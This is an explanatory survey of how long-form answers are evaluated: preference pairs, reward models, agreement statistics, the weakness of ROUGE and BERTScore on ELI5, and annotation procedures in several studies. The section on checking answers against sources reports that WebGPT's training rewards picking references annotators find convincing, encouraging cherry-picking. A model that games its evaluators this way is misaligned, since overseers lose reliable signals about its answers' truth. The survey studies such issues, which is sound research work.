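# Judging Long-Form Answers: Human Preferences, Annotator Disagreement and Evaluation Benchmarks

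## Long-form questions, preference pairs and reward models

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering an open question with an explanation of several sentences or more. It became a distinct research area in 2019 and now covers much of what people ask of chatbots and of "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write a cited report. Evaluation is difficult because an open question has many good answers, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Developers therefore usually define quality by preference. They show people two answers to the same question and record which one people choose. They then build programs that predict these choices and use them to train and rank other systems.

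Short factual questions can be graded without preference pairs or reward models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains the grading of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The grader, itself a language model, compares the reply with the reference answer, Wout Weghorst, and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of his goals is correct. A reply that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and so is one that names both men, because the extra name contradicts the reference. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The grader doesn't need to know about football, because the question writers have already made sure that each question has only one answer. For example,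 they could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because the answer could be a city or a law firm, so they had to ask for the city or for the company. A second person then answered every question independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. The same three labels are still in use, for example in the grader prompt of *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters.

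In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had an expert compare two answers to the open question of why people lose the hair on top of the head first and keep it at the sides. The first, written by a language model, explained that follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to the hormone dihydrotestosterone and added that hair at the sides and back gets less sun. The second, written by a Reddit user, called the matter unsettled and offered one theory, that the growing skull and muscles stretch a band of tissue over the top of the head. The expert chose the first answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, while the second relied on a single theory that might not be accurate. The expert also noted that both answers left out genetics.

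The grader of the baldness answers has to know or find out whether each claim is true, decide what the answer should cover, and weigh omissions against errors and confusing sentences. This case was decided by completeness, which Xu and colleagues define as whether an answer deals with everything the question calls for. Another reader might reasonably have preferred the forum user's answer because it admitted that the science was unsettled.

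### What counts as a long-form question

Researchers define long-form question answering differently. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, require a system to retrieve relevant documents and use them to write a paragraph-length answer. Read strictly, this excludes a model that answers from memory, even if its text is identical. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *LFQA-E*, allow both approaches. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, classifies a question, such as "How does my car engine work?", as long-form if neither a brief reply nor a phrase copied from a source would easily answer it.

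Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, list half a dozen earlier definitions of a long-form question and find them inconsistent. They needed a definition because they wanted to select long-form questions automatically from some 900,000 prompts. Under theirs, a long-form question expresses one well-defined need for information, and answering it takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description grounded in fact. They exclude requests for personal advice or recommendations, yes-or-no questions, creative writing, tasks that call only for code, and prompts that combine loosely related questions. They don't classify questions by answer length, because one question can have correct answers of quite different lengths.

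A question about which laptop to buy falls outside this definition, though it may well get a long and careful answer. The rule about bundled questions is harder to apply. One item that Xu and colleagues gave their experts was whether the body absorbs all blood clots, how it does so, and whether location makes a difference. A strict reader could count that as three questions. The broad sense of LFQA, an open question answered with an explanation of several sentences or more, covers all these cases, but results from two datasets may still rest on rather different kinds of question.

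### The ELI5 dataset

Most of the field's early work used one dataset, *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019). It comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. For example, users asked how jellyfish manage without a brain and why stale Oreos go soft while stale bread goes hard. About 45% of the questions are "why" questions and 27% are "how" questions. The average answer is 130 words long, compared with two or three words in earlier datasets such as TriviaQA and SQuAD.

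Fan and colleagues used the forum's votes to select questions and reference answers. They collected threads up to July 2018 and kept each question that had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold. This left 272,000 questions. The highest-scoring answer to each question became the reference answer, which a system's output would have to resemble. They also gave systems a document of about 850 words for each question, assembled from passages in the 100 most relevant web pages.

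A vote shows that a reader liked an answer, but the reader may not know the subject. The top-voted answer is also often not the only good one, since 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that passed the same test. Fan and colleagues still scored systems partly with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference. Krishna and colleagues later showed that ROUGE is uninformative for long answers. Fan and colleagues' 2019 paper also used an early version of the method that largely replaced ROUGE, in which crowdworkers read a question with answers from two systems and chose the one they preferred, considering readability and accuracy.

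### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of one question, two answers to it, and a label saying which answer someone preferred. The baldness example is a complete pair, in which the label marks the model's answer as preferred. Training datasets usually call the preferred answer "chosen" and the other one "rejected". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with such data, warns against reading "chosen" as "correct", since it only means better than the other answer shown. Both answers may be right or both wrong, and if two answers about baldness both leave out genetics, the label doesn't record the omission.

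Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, give the usual reasons for collecting comparisons instead of marks out of ten. When there is no single correct answer, annotators find it difficult to put an absolute number on quality, whereas comparing two things comes naturally to people. Annotators who only compare answers also do not have to learn precise definitions of several criteria and apply them consistently. However, a preference label alone does not record the reason for the choice. If two people pick the same answer, one for its accuracy and the other for its brevity, the dataset will show them in full agreement.

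Annotators, who label the answers, may be crowd workers with no special knowledge of the topic or experts in it. The labeling form limits what they can express. Some forms force a choice between A and B, while others allow a tie, an option that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another textbook, also describes. Others provide a scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. An eight-step scale has no middle, so the annotator has to lean one way. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these finer judgments to a two-way label before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

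### From preferences to scores

A reward model, or preference model, is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a numerical score. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its text output with a single number. The model reads the question together with one answer and returns the score for that answer. But the training data contain no scores, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, and which people also use to rank chess players and sports teams. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, the Bradley-Terry model gives

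P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that A will win 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from separately trained reward models are not comparable. The formula also places all answers to a question on a single scale. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A must score 2 above C and beat it 88% of the time. Annotators as a group may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.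 The basic formula doesn't allow for ties either.

The 73% is also ambiguous. The same score difference could come from a group in which 73 out of 100 people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or from 100 people who all find the choice difficult and lean slightly towards A.

The main alternative to a reward model is a language-model judge, a general language model prompted to score answers or pick the better one. Lambert reprints an influential prompt from a chat evaluation called MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the model to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The model must write a short explanation before giving a verdict for answer A, answer B or a tie. It is also told to ignore the order and length of the answers, though it may not comply. Such a judge needs no preference data, and a developer can change the criteria by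 editing the prompt. Its verdict on the same pair can vary between runs, so Jahan and colleagues run the judge three times on each pair and take the majority verdict.

### How scores train and compare systems

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A system writes several answers to one question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the top score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the system itself. During training, the reward model scores the system's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally add a penalty to keep the system from drifting too far from its starting point. In both uses, the reward model's mistakes carry over into the answers. If it scores long answers too highly, best-of-N sampling will favor long answers and RLHF will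 train the system to write them.

Preferences can also be used to compare finished systems. Researchers put the same questions to each system and count how often people prefer one system's answer to another's. The Bradley-Terry formula also applies here, with a score for each system rather than each answer. A system that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73% of their comparisons. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare the replies of two models, has ranked models in this way. The method can rank two systems that nobody has compared directly, provided that both have been compared with the same other systems.

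### Measuring agreement

An evaluator is anything automatic that scores or ranks answers, whether an overlap measure like ROUGE, a reward model or a language-model judge. Testing an evaluator is called meta-evaluation, and it usually means comparing the evaluator's verdicts with those of people. The plainest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators, or an annotator and an evaluator, give the same label. When the labels are evenly split between two answers, though, a coin toss already achieves 50%. Kappa corrects for this:

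kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each pick answer A half of the time and agree on 75% of the pairs. If they chose independently, they would both pick A in a quarter of cases and both pick B in another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement drops to a third, and the same 75% gives a kappa of about 0.63. Agreement percentages from studies with and without a tie option are therefore not directly comparable.

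Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Many authors, including Xu and colleagues, use labels from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, which describes values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate" and up to 0.80 as "substantial". These boundaries are conventions, so an evaluator that reaches "moderate" agreement with people may or may not be good enough for a given purpose.

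Researchers often compare two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of item pairs the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Six systems form 15 pairs, so two rankings of them that differ by one swap of neighbours have a tau of (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87.

Hwang and colleagues compare an evaluator's scores with annotators' labels at two levels, using a variant of tau that allows for ties. At the instance level, they compare each score with the annotator's label for the same item. At the system level, they average the scores and the labels for each system, then compare the averages. Averaging cancels out much of the random error in single verdicts, so an evaluator can rank systems correctly and still be unreliable at judging which of two particular answers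 is better.

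## Why comparison with a reference answer fails

Before language models could act as graders, researchers usually marked short answers by exact match. A program converts the answer and the reference to lower case, deletes articles and punctuation, and awards a point only if the resulting strings are identical. If a question has several accepted answers, such as "Wout Weghorst" and "Weghorst", matching one of them is enough. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a paper on biomedical question answering, still uses this score as part of its training reward. Exact match works because a short factual question has few enough correct answers to list. It rejects a correct answer with an unlisted spelling, but a wrong answer almost never matches.

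Two good paragraphs about baldness will never be identical, so exact match would give every long answer zero. For some questions, a program can search the answer for short strings that it should contain. ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, provides lists of these strings. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of model answers to 50 ASQA questions. The string search had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. ROUGE-L, the most common measure of a long answer's overlap with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.11. Open questions have no such list, so researchers replaced exact match with partial credit for resembling the reference.

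### How ROUGE-L works

ROUGE is a family of measures designed for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. From its length the program calculates:

precision = LCS / number of words in the answer

recall = LCS / number of words in the reference

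F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the answer contains much that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the answer omits much of the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines basic ROUGE-L as recall alone, which a system could raise just by writing more. The F-score counters this because it is high only when precision and recall are both high. When a question has several references, evaluators usually keep the highest score.

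Suppose the reference is "The follicles on top of the head are more sensitive to the hormone DHT", which has 14 words.

| Answer | LCS | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "The follicles on top of the head are less sensitive to the hormone DHT." | 13 | 13/14 | 13/14 | 0.93 |
| Correct: "DHT shrinks hair roots at the crown sooner than those at the sides." | 2 | 2/13 | 2/14 | 0.15 |

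The wrong answer reverses the explanation but loses credit for only one word. The correct answer's whole score comes from matching the word "the" twice. The correct answer and the reference also both contain "DHT", but it comes first in the answer and last in the reference, so it can't be part of the same subsequence as the two matches of "the".

### BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. BERTScore then matches each word of the answer to the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. To get recall, it matches each word of the reference to the most similar word in the answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives the formulas and describes BLEURT as a learned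 regression, in which a model trained to approximate human quality ratings takes the answer and the reference and outputs one number. BERTScore can give credit for "crown" where the reference has "top", and BLEURT can learn that some differences matter more than others.

An answer can use similar words to the reference and still make the opposite claim. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark in which models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, tested this by giving models either the real studies or versions with negated findings. Average BERTScores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 for conclusions based on the real studies and from 0.840 to 0.845 for those based on the negated versions. Four of the six model set-ups scored slightly higher with the negated versions.

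Those numbers are also high for a reason largely unrelated to quality. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored five models' answers to questions from the forum AskReddit against the human replies, then repeated the scoring with answers to different questions. The matched answers had BERTScores of 85.3 to 86.6 out of 100, only one to three points above the mismatched ones. A reader could easily mistake a BERTScore of 86 for strong agreement with the reference.

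### Testing ROUGE-L on ELI5

Krishna and colleagues built a system that ranked first on a public ELI5 leaderboard, then examined what its score meant. For each question, the system retrieved seven Wikipedia paragraphs, and a 486-million-parameter language model wrote an answer from them. The leaderboard scored each answer by its highest ROUGE-L match with any reference answer.

To put the score in context, they calculated lower bounds from two texts that don't answer the question. One was the question copied five times, and the other was a random answer from the training data. For upper bounds, they used human answers, about 12 per question. For each question, they scored the longest answer against the others, and also found the two answers that matched each other best. The table gives the results on the validation questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems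 that also retrieved documents.

| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best match between two human answers | 26.2 |

Copying the question scored higher than both earlier systems and came within about a point of the longest human answer. The new system outscored that human answer by three points, but when volunteers compared the two, they preferred the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%, and called the rest ties. They judged the human answer more factually correct in 76% of cases and the system's in 2%.

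The upper bounds may be somewhat too low. Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, so their answers probably overlap less than independent ones would. This could explain part of the human answers' low scores, but not why repeating the question scored higher than two working systems. In one example, about shielding electronics with a Faraday cage, the human answer scored 18.6, a reply to an unrelated question about "fast lanes" scored 19.4, and a highly repetitive answer from the system scored 24.8.

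Length accounted for some of the system's lead. When Krishna and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each answer, ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that tenth to fill the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so padding alone has little effect. Xian and colleagues, however, found that longer answers had lower ROUGE-L and BERTScore values. The effect of length probably depends on how long the references are. Adding words to an answer shorter than its reference can raise recall, but adding them to one that is already longer mostly lowers precision. *CRISS* (2026), a paper on a chatbot for cancer registrars, reports low ROUGE scores because the chatbot's explanations were longer than the concise references. Its evaluation therefore gives more weight to other measures.

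### Retrieval and overlapping questions

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether their system needed the documents it retrieved. Without retraining it, they replaced the seven retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. People preferred the answers based on the retrieved paragraphs in 40% of comparisons and those based on random ones in 33%, with 27% ties. When the researchers sampled the system's words more freely, the preference reversed, with 37% for random paragraphs and 31% for retrieved ones.

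ROUGE-L agreed with people here, who also saw little difference between the answers. But the experiment exposed a gap in the leaderboard's design. The leaderboard counted an answer's ROUGE-L in the combined score only if annotators had marked the top retrieved document as relevant, but it did not check whether the answer drew on that document. A team could have attached a good search engine to a model that answered from memory and received credit for both. Krishna and colleagues recommend running the random-document test routinely.

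Part of the explanation was overlap between the dataset's training and validation sets. For 300 validation questions, the researchers retrieved the seven most similar training questions and had three crowd workers label each pair. Of the validation questions, 81% had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic. The workers' agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.29), so the true figure could be somewhat different from 81%. ELI5's creators had tried to separate the two sets by comparing words, which misses questions that have the same meaning but different wording.

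The training data often included answers to nearly the same question, so a model trained on them needed Wikipedia less. Even copying the longest answer from the seven similar training questions scored 21.1, again above both earlier retrieval systems.

The retrieval result concerns one small system from 2021, and today's models may make much better use of documents. The bounds, however, don't depend on which system wrote the answers, because they describe ROUGE-L and the ELI5 references.

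### Choosing the longer answer

Xu and colleagues tested whether other metrics could predict which answer people prefer. They used pairs of answers judged by their own experts, pairs from Krishna and colleagues' study, and pairs from WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021 that searched the web before answering. They counted a metric as correct when it gave the preferred answer the higher score. As a baseline, they chose the longer answer. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Random choice would score 50%.

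| Pairs | Number | Longer answer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by experts | 129 | 68 | 58 | 57 | 62 |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 52 | 53 | 57 | 52 |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 57 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 419 | 61 | 43 | 46 | 42 |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 370 | 48 | 52 | 61 | 56 |

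The expert row needs some caution because the three reference-based metrics cover only 109 of its pairs. The history questions had no second Reddit answer to use as a reference. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so ROUGE's 58% may be no better than chance, and the gap between it and the length baseline is also uncertain. The larger sets are stronger evidence against these metrics. BERTScore did best on one set from Krishna and colleagues' study but did worse than chance on the other, where people had preferred the human answer 81% of the time.

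Xu and colleagues also tried metrics that need no reference, such as the probability a language model assigns to the question given the answer. No untrained metric got above 63% on any of the five sets, and even a version of GPT-3 trained on preference data reached only 69% on the expert pairs. QAFactEval, which checks whether automatically generated questions get the same replies from an answer and its source documents, did better at the narrower task of judging factuality. It matched people's factuality judgments on 69% of 149 WebGPT pairs, but only 50% of their overall preferences between human and model answers.

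Length probably predicted the experts' choices well because the experts cared about completeness, as in the baldness example. In economics and law, the model's answers were typically longer than those from Reddit, and experts chose the model's answer 90% of the time. In history, the human answers were much longer, averaging 356 words, and experts mostly preferred them.

This advantage disappears when extra words add no coverage. The model-against-model pairs in Krishna and colleagues' study came from variants of one system that tended to repeat itself. In its answer about why boats are white, the statement that there are many other reasons appears twice. The longer answer won only 48% of the time on these pairs. WebGPT's crowd annotators often valued conciseness, and they preferred the shorter answer in 62% of cases when judging the coherence of human and model answers.

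### Do better references help?

ELI5's references come from forum users and were selected by votes, so the references may be at fault rather than the method. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this view in *BLEUBERI*. They had strong language models write references for about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, then compared the answers BLEU scored higher with those the site's users preferred. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of an answer's sequences of one to four words appear in the references and penalizes answers that are too short.

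With five references, BLEU matched users' preferences on 74.2% of pairs, compared with about 77% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for choosing the longer answer. The quality of the references made a large difference. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72%, while one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, gave 69.5%. Chang and colleagues also trained models with BLEU as the reward, and these performed nearly as well as models trained with a reward model.

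This seriously challenges the view that word overlap is useless, but the test was easier than most long-form evaluation. Chang and colleagues had removed ties and long texts, and the prompts included coding and other tasks with fairly constrained answers. In one prompt, the user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The reference gave 6.1 billion, and the better answer got much of its score from containing that number and the right headings. This is close to the short-answer case, where someone can write down most of what a correct reply must contain.

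Xian and colleagues also found that scores based on reference answers match human ratings better on factual questions than on open ones. When they calculated correlations separately for each of seven models, ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 on factual questions about Wikipedia pages, and from −0.14 to 0.29 on open questions from Yahoo! Answers. BERTScore showed the same pattern.

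Comparison with a reference remains unreliable even when experts write or check the reference. Experts confirmed that each reference in Fan and colleagues' *LFQA-E* covered the key points, but ROUGE-1 still reached only 52.6% accuracy and BERTScore 53.3%, compared with 47.7% for length. These figures are not directly comparable with BLEU's 74.2%, because *LFQA-E* counted ties as a third label and deliberately used answers close in quality.

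For *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected medical questions, most with several reference answers written by professionals. On three English sets, ROUGE-L's average correlation with experts' overall ratings was between 0.15 and 0.20, and BERTScore's was between 0.20 and 0.41. The stronger language-model judges reached 0.34 to 0.43, which is more consistent but still not a close match with the experts. Using BERTScore's best match instead of averaging over all the references made little difference.

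Adding more references has mixed results. *References Matter* (2025), a study of summaries, found that the metrics' correlation with human judgments rose steadily on one dataset and stayed flat or fell slightly on another. Krishnappa and colleagues used a median of 14 human replies per question as references. ROUGE-L scores were 17 to 22 for real answers and about 12 for mismatched ones, a much clearer separation than on ELI5, though these answers were all meant to be under 50 words. The metrics still didn't produce a stable ranking of the five models. BERTScore's precision seemed to separate them, but most of the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. The models may have been about equally good, since three language-model judges found only small differences and no human comparison had established which model was best.

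### When good answers share little content

Researchers still use overlap scores despite these results. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a paper by participants in a shared task on scientific question answering, describes ROUGE and BERTScore as the organizers' main measures of answer quality. Other researchers now give the reference to a language-model judge, which can recognize a paraphrase and detect when "less" has replaced "more". *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that this brings only modest gains unless the prompt explains how to use the reference. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), a judge with a reference performed best, but its accuracy was only 67.4%.

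A metric that recognizes paraphrases solves the problem of wording, but two good answers may also make different points. Krishna and colleagues give the example of "What causes traffic?", which one person could answer with road design, another with drivers' reactions and a third with an analogy. Each answer would have low recall against the other two. More references help only if one of them takes the same approach as the answer. A correct and useful point missing from all of them still earns no credit, and may even lower the score by reducing precision.

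In one of the prompts in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, the judge must choose the answer more similar to the reference. If a reference answer about baldness covered only hormones and sunlight, a judge following this instruction would have reason to mark down an answer that correctly explained the role of genetics.

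## How people's preferences are collected

Comparison with a reference answer is unreliable, so researchers ask people to choose between answers. An annotator typically reads a question and two answers in a web form, then picks one. Researchers have to decide who the annotators are, what they can look up, what they must judge, and whether they can declare a tie.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences between research reports for more than 5,000 questions. Their 16 annotators all had at least a master's degree. Reviewers and a language model first removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganized citations, and kept the best two for each question. Lv and colleagues wanted close pairs because a model learns little about fine distinctions from comparing a good report with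 an obviously bad one. For each pair, at least three annotators then chose the report they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. The majority's choice became the label, so a two-to-one split was recorded the same way as a unanimous vote.

### Volunteers and unfamiliar topics

For their ELI5 study, Krishna and colleagues had 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, compare pairs of answers. The volunteers saw the two answers in random order and judged which one answered the question better, which was more coherent and less repetitive, and which was more factually correct. They could choose a tie on any of the three, and those short of time gave priority to the first judgment. They could also use a search engine, although the researchers suggested keeping to Wikipedia.

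In interviews afterwards, the volunteers described two main difficulties. ELI5 covers subjects from history to biology, and the volunteers often didn't know enough about a topic to tell whether an answer was correct. Even with Wikipedia available, they thought experts would be better judges. They also found the length of the answers tiring. Judging a pair took about two minutes on average, and many pairs needed concentration, especially when an answer was partly correct but then repeated or contradicted itself. Sometimes both answers were very good or both very poor.

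Two minutes leaves almost no time to check facts. Xu and colleagues counted an average of 300 words in this study's human answers and 182 in the model answers, so most people would need about two minutes just to read one of each. The volunteers strongly preferred the human answers on factual correctness, but this probably reflects how plausible the answers seemed more than any checking.

The result also depended on which question the volunteers were answering. In one test, they compared two versions of the same system, one that kept to more likely words and one that chose words more freely. They preferred the first version for how well it answered the question, by 65 choices to 48, but the second for coherence, by 79 to 42. The difference in how well they answered could be due to chance. The difference in coherence is less likely to be, and a single overall label would not have shown it.

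Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation is necessary but annotators need simpler tasks, since crowd workers are unlikely to read long texts closely. They mention an existing method that reveals a text one sentence at a time and counts how many sentences pass as human writing. This is easier for annotators, but it measures how human the text seems, so a fluent wrong answer could score well.

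### Checking answers against their sources

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, tried to make factual judgments easier by showing annotators each answer alongside its sources. Their system saved extracts from web pages as it searched, then cited them in its answer. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, 98% of them on ELI5 questions.

The annotators were 56 freelance contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. Before starting, each completed a paid trial of a few hours so that the researchers could check their work. OpenAI paid by the hour, so contractors gained nothing by rushing. The five most active contractors supplied about half of the project's data, so their tastes probably influenced the labels strongly.

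The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers for unsupported and irrelevant material, useful information, and coherence.
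7. Choose the more useful answer overall, on a five-step scale with "Equally good" in the middle.

Contractors used their own judgment for the final verdict but followed a rough order of priorities. Avoiding unsupported information mattered most, followed by answering the core question. Extra helpful information, coherence and avoiding irrelevant material mattered less. A well-sourced answer that only partly addressed the question could therefore beat a direct answer with an unsupported claim.

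A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step only 10% of the time, and otherwise only the final verdict was required. Nakano and colleagues trained their reward model on that verdict alone, and merged "much better" with "better". Training the model to predict some of the other annotations as well didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps may still have made contractors read more carefully before they chose.

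Contractors counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether it was true, so they could catch some errors by reading carefully, without expertise. One contractor marked down an answer for calling pi bonds, a type of chemical bond, the weakest, because its sources supported only the claim that they are weaker than sigma bonds. Contractors still found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

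A support check can't show whether the sources are correct or give a fair picture of the evidence. The system chooses its own references, so training rewards it for picking ones that annotators will find convincing. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages cherry-picking. In a separate test on common misconceptions, WebGPT was asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, and it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Rating the trustworthiness of sources gives some protection against such answers, but it depends on the contractor's judgment. Missing information is even harder to notice. An answer about baldness could cite good sources on hormones and pass every check without mentioning genetics.

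Nakano and colleagues used a simpler procedure to compare WebGPT with the top-voted Reddit answers. They removed the citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors, who had not seen the detailed instructions. These contractors judged accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and used a search engine to check claims they weren't sure about. The contractors had to treat a claim as accurate if it had been true at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president.

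With ties counted as half, annotators preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the Reddit answers 69% of the time. Under the full procedure, they preferred the model's answers 56% of the time to those human contractors wrote using the same browsing tool. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% more meaningful because the model and the contractors both cited sources, wrote in similar styles and followed similar instructions. WebGPT's answers differed in style from the Reddit answers even without citations, so annotators may have been able to tell them apart. The gap between the two percentages doesn't measure the effect of the instructions, because the competing answers also changed.

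### Experts who explain their choices

Xu and colleagues instead addressed the volunteers' lack of knowledge by hiring experts. They paid 35 candidates to try the task on five questions each, and kept the 13 who met the requirements and were willing to continue. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields. Biology and history had three experts each, and physics and economics had two each. Chemistry, law, and technology and computer science had one each.

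The experts judged 140 pairs of answers, 20 from each field. In 75 pairs, one answer came from a GPT-3 model and the other was a highly upvoted answer from Reddit. Each of the other 65 pairs contained two Reddit answers, one with many more votes than the other, with votes used as a rough sign of quality. All the questions dated from the second half of 2021, after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the replies. Every expert in a field judged all 20 of its pairs, which produced 260 judgments. The 60 pairs in fields with a single expert received one judgment each.

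Experts had to choose answer A or answer B, with no ties allowed. They also recorded whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. The form listed points to consider, including false assumptions in the question, neglected parts of the question, irrelevant material, and whether the answers were easy to follow. For a factual error, the expert had to quote the passage, explain the mistake and, if possible, link to a source. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. They received $3.25 per judgment ($845 in total), which works out to $6.50 to $13 an hour.

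To find out what influenced the choices, Xu and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen expert explanations with 50 by WebGPT's contractors, all about pairs with one human and one model answer. They recorded which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which it described as decisive. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and contractors 20 times. Experts called completeness decisive 12 times and contractors 6 times. Ease of understanding was the most common decisive quality in both groups. Contractors were more likely than experts to decide based on conciseness or specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject.

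The experts could use their own knowledge to spot errors. One objected to a Reddit user's claim that blood thinners help break down clots, saying they can't do this. A contractor comparing that answer with its sources could have found the mistake only if one of the sources covered the point. Experts also valued simple explanations. One preferred an answer that compared sleep to charging a phone in airplane mode, and anesthesia to switching it off without charging it.

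The differences between the groups may have causes other than expertise. The groups judged different questions, and WebGPT's answers came with citations while GPT-3's did not. The experts' form specifically asked about factual errors and neglected parts of the question, whereas WebGPT's contractors could skip the explanation. The experts' explanations also averaged 174 words, against 46 for the contractors', which left more room to mention each quality. With only 50 explanations per group, a difference of 12 against 6 could easily be chance. The difference in factuality is too large to be chance, but the form and the length of the explanations may account for part of it. The evidence that ease of understanding matters is more convincing because it appeared in both groups despite these differences.

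Xu and colleagues also tested whether a program could match the experts' explanations to the answers. They hid the letters A and B in each explanation and had T5, an older language model, fill them in. The largest version of T5 scored 76%. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the score fell to 28%, which suggests that the explanations described identifiable features of the answers and didn't just express general approval.

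### What a careful label costs

| Study | Annotators | Task | Tie allowed | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 20 volunteers | Up to three choices | Yes | About 2 minutes |
| Nakano and colleagues | 56 contractors | Choice after reading cited sources | Yes | About 10 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 experts | Choice and written explanation | No | 15–30 minutes |

Full research reports take longer to read, and Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three of them.

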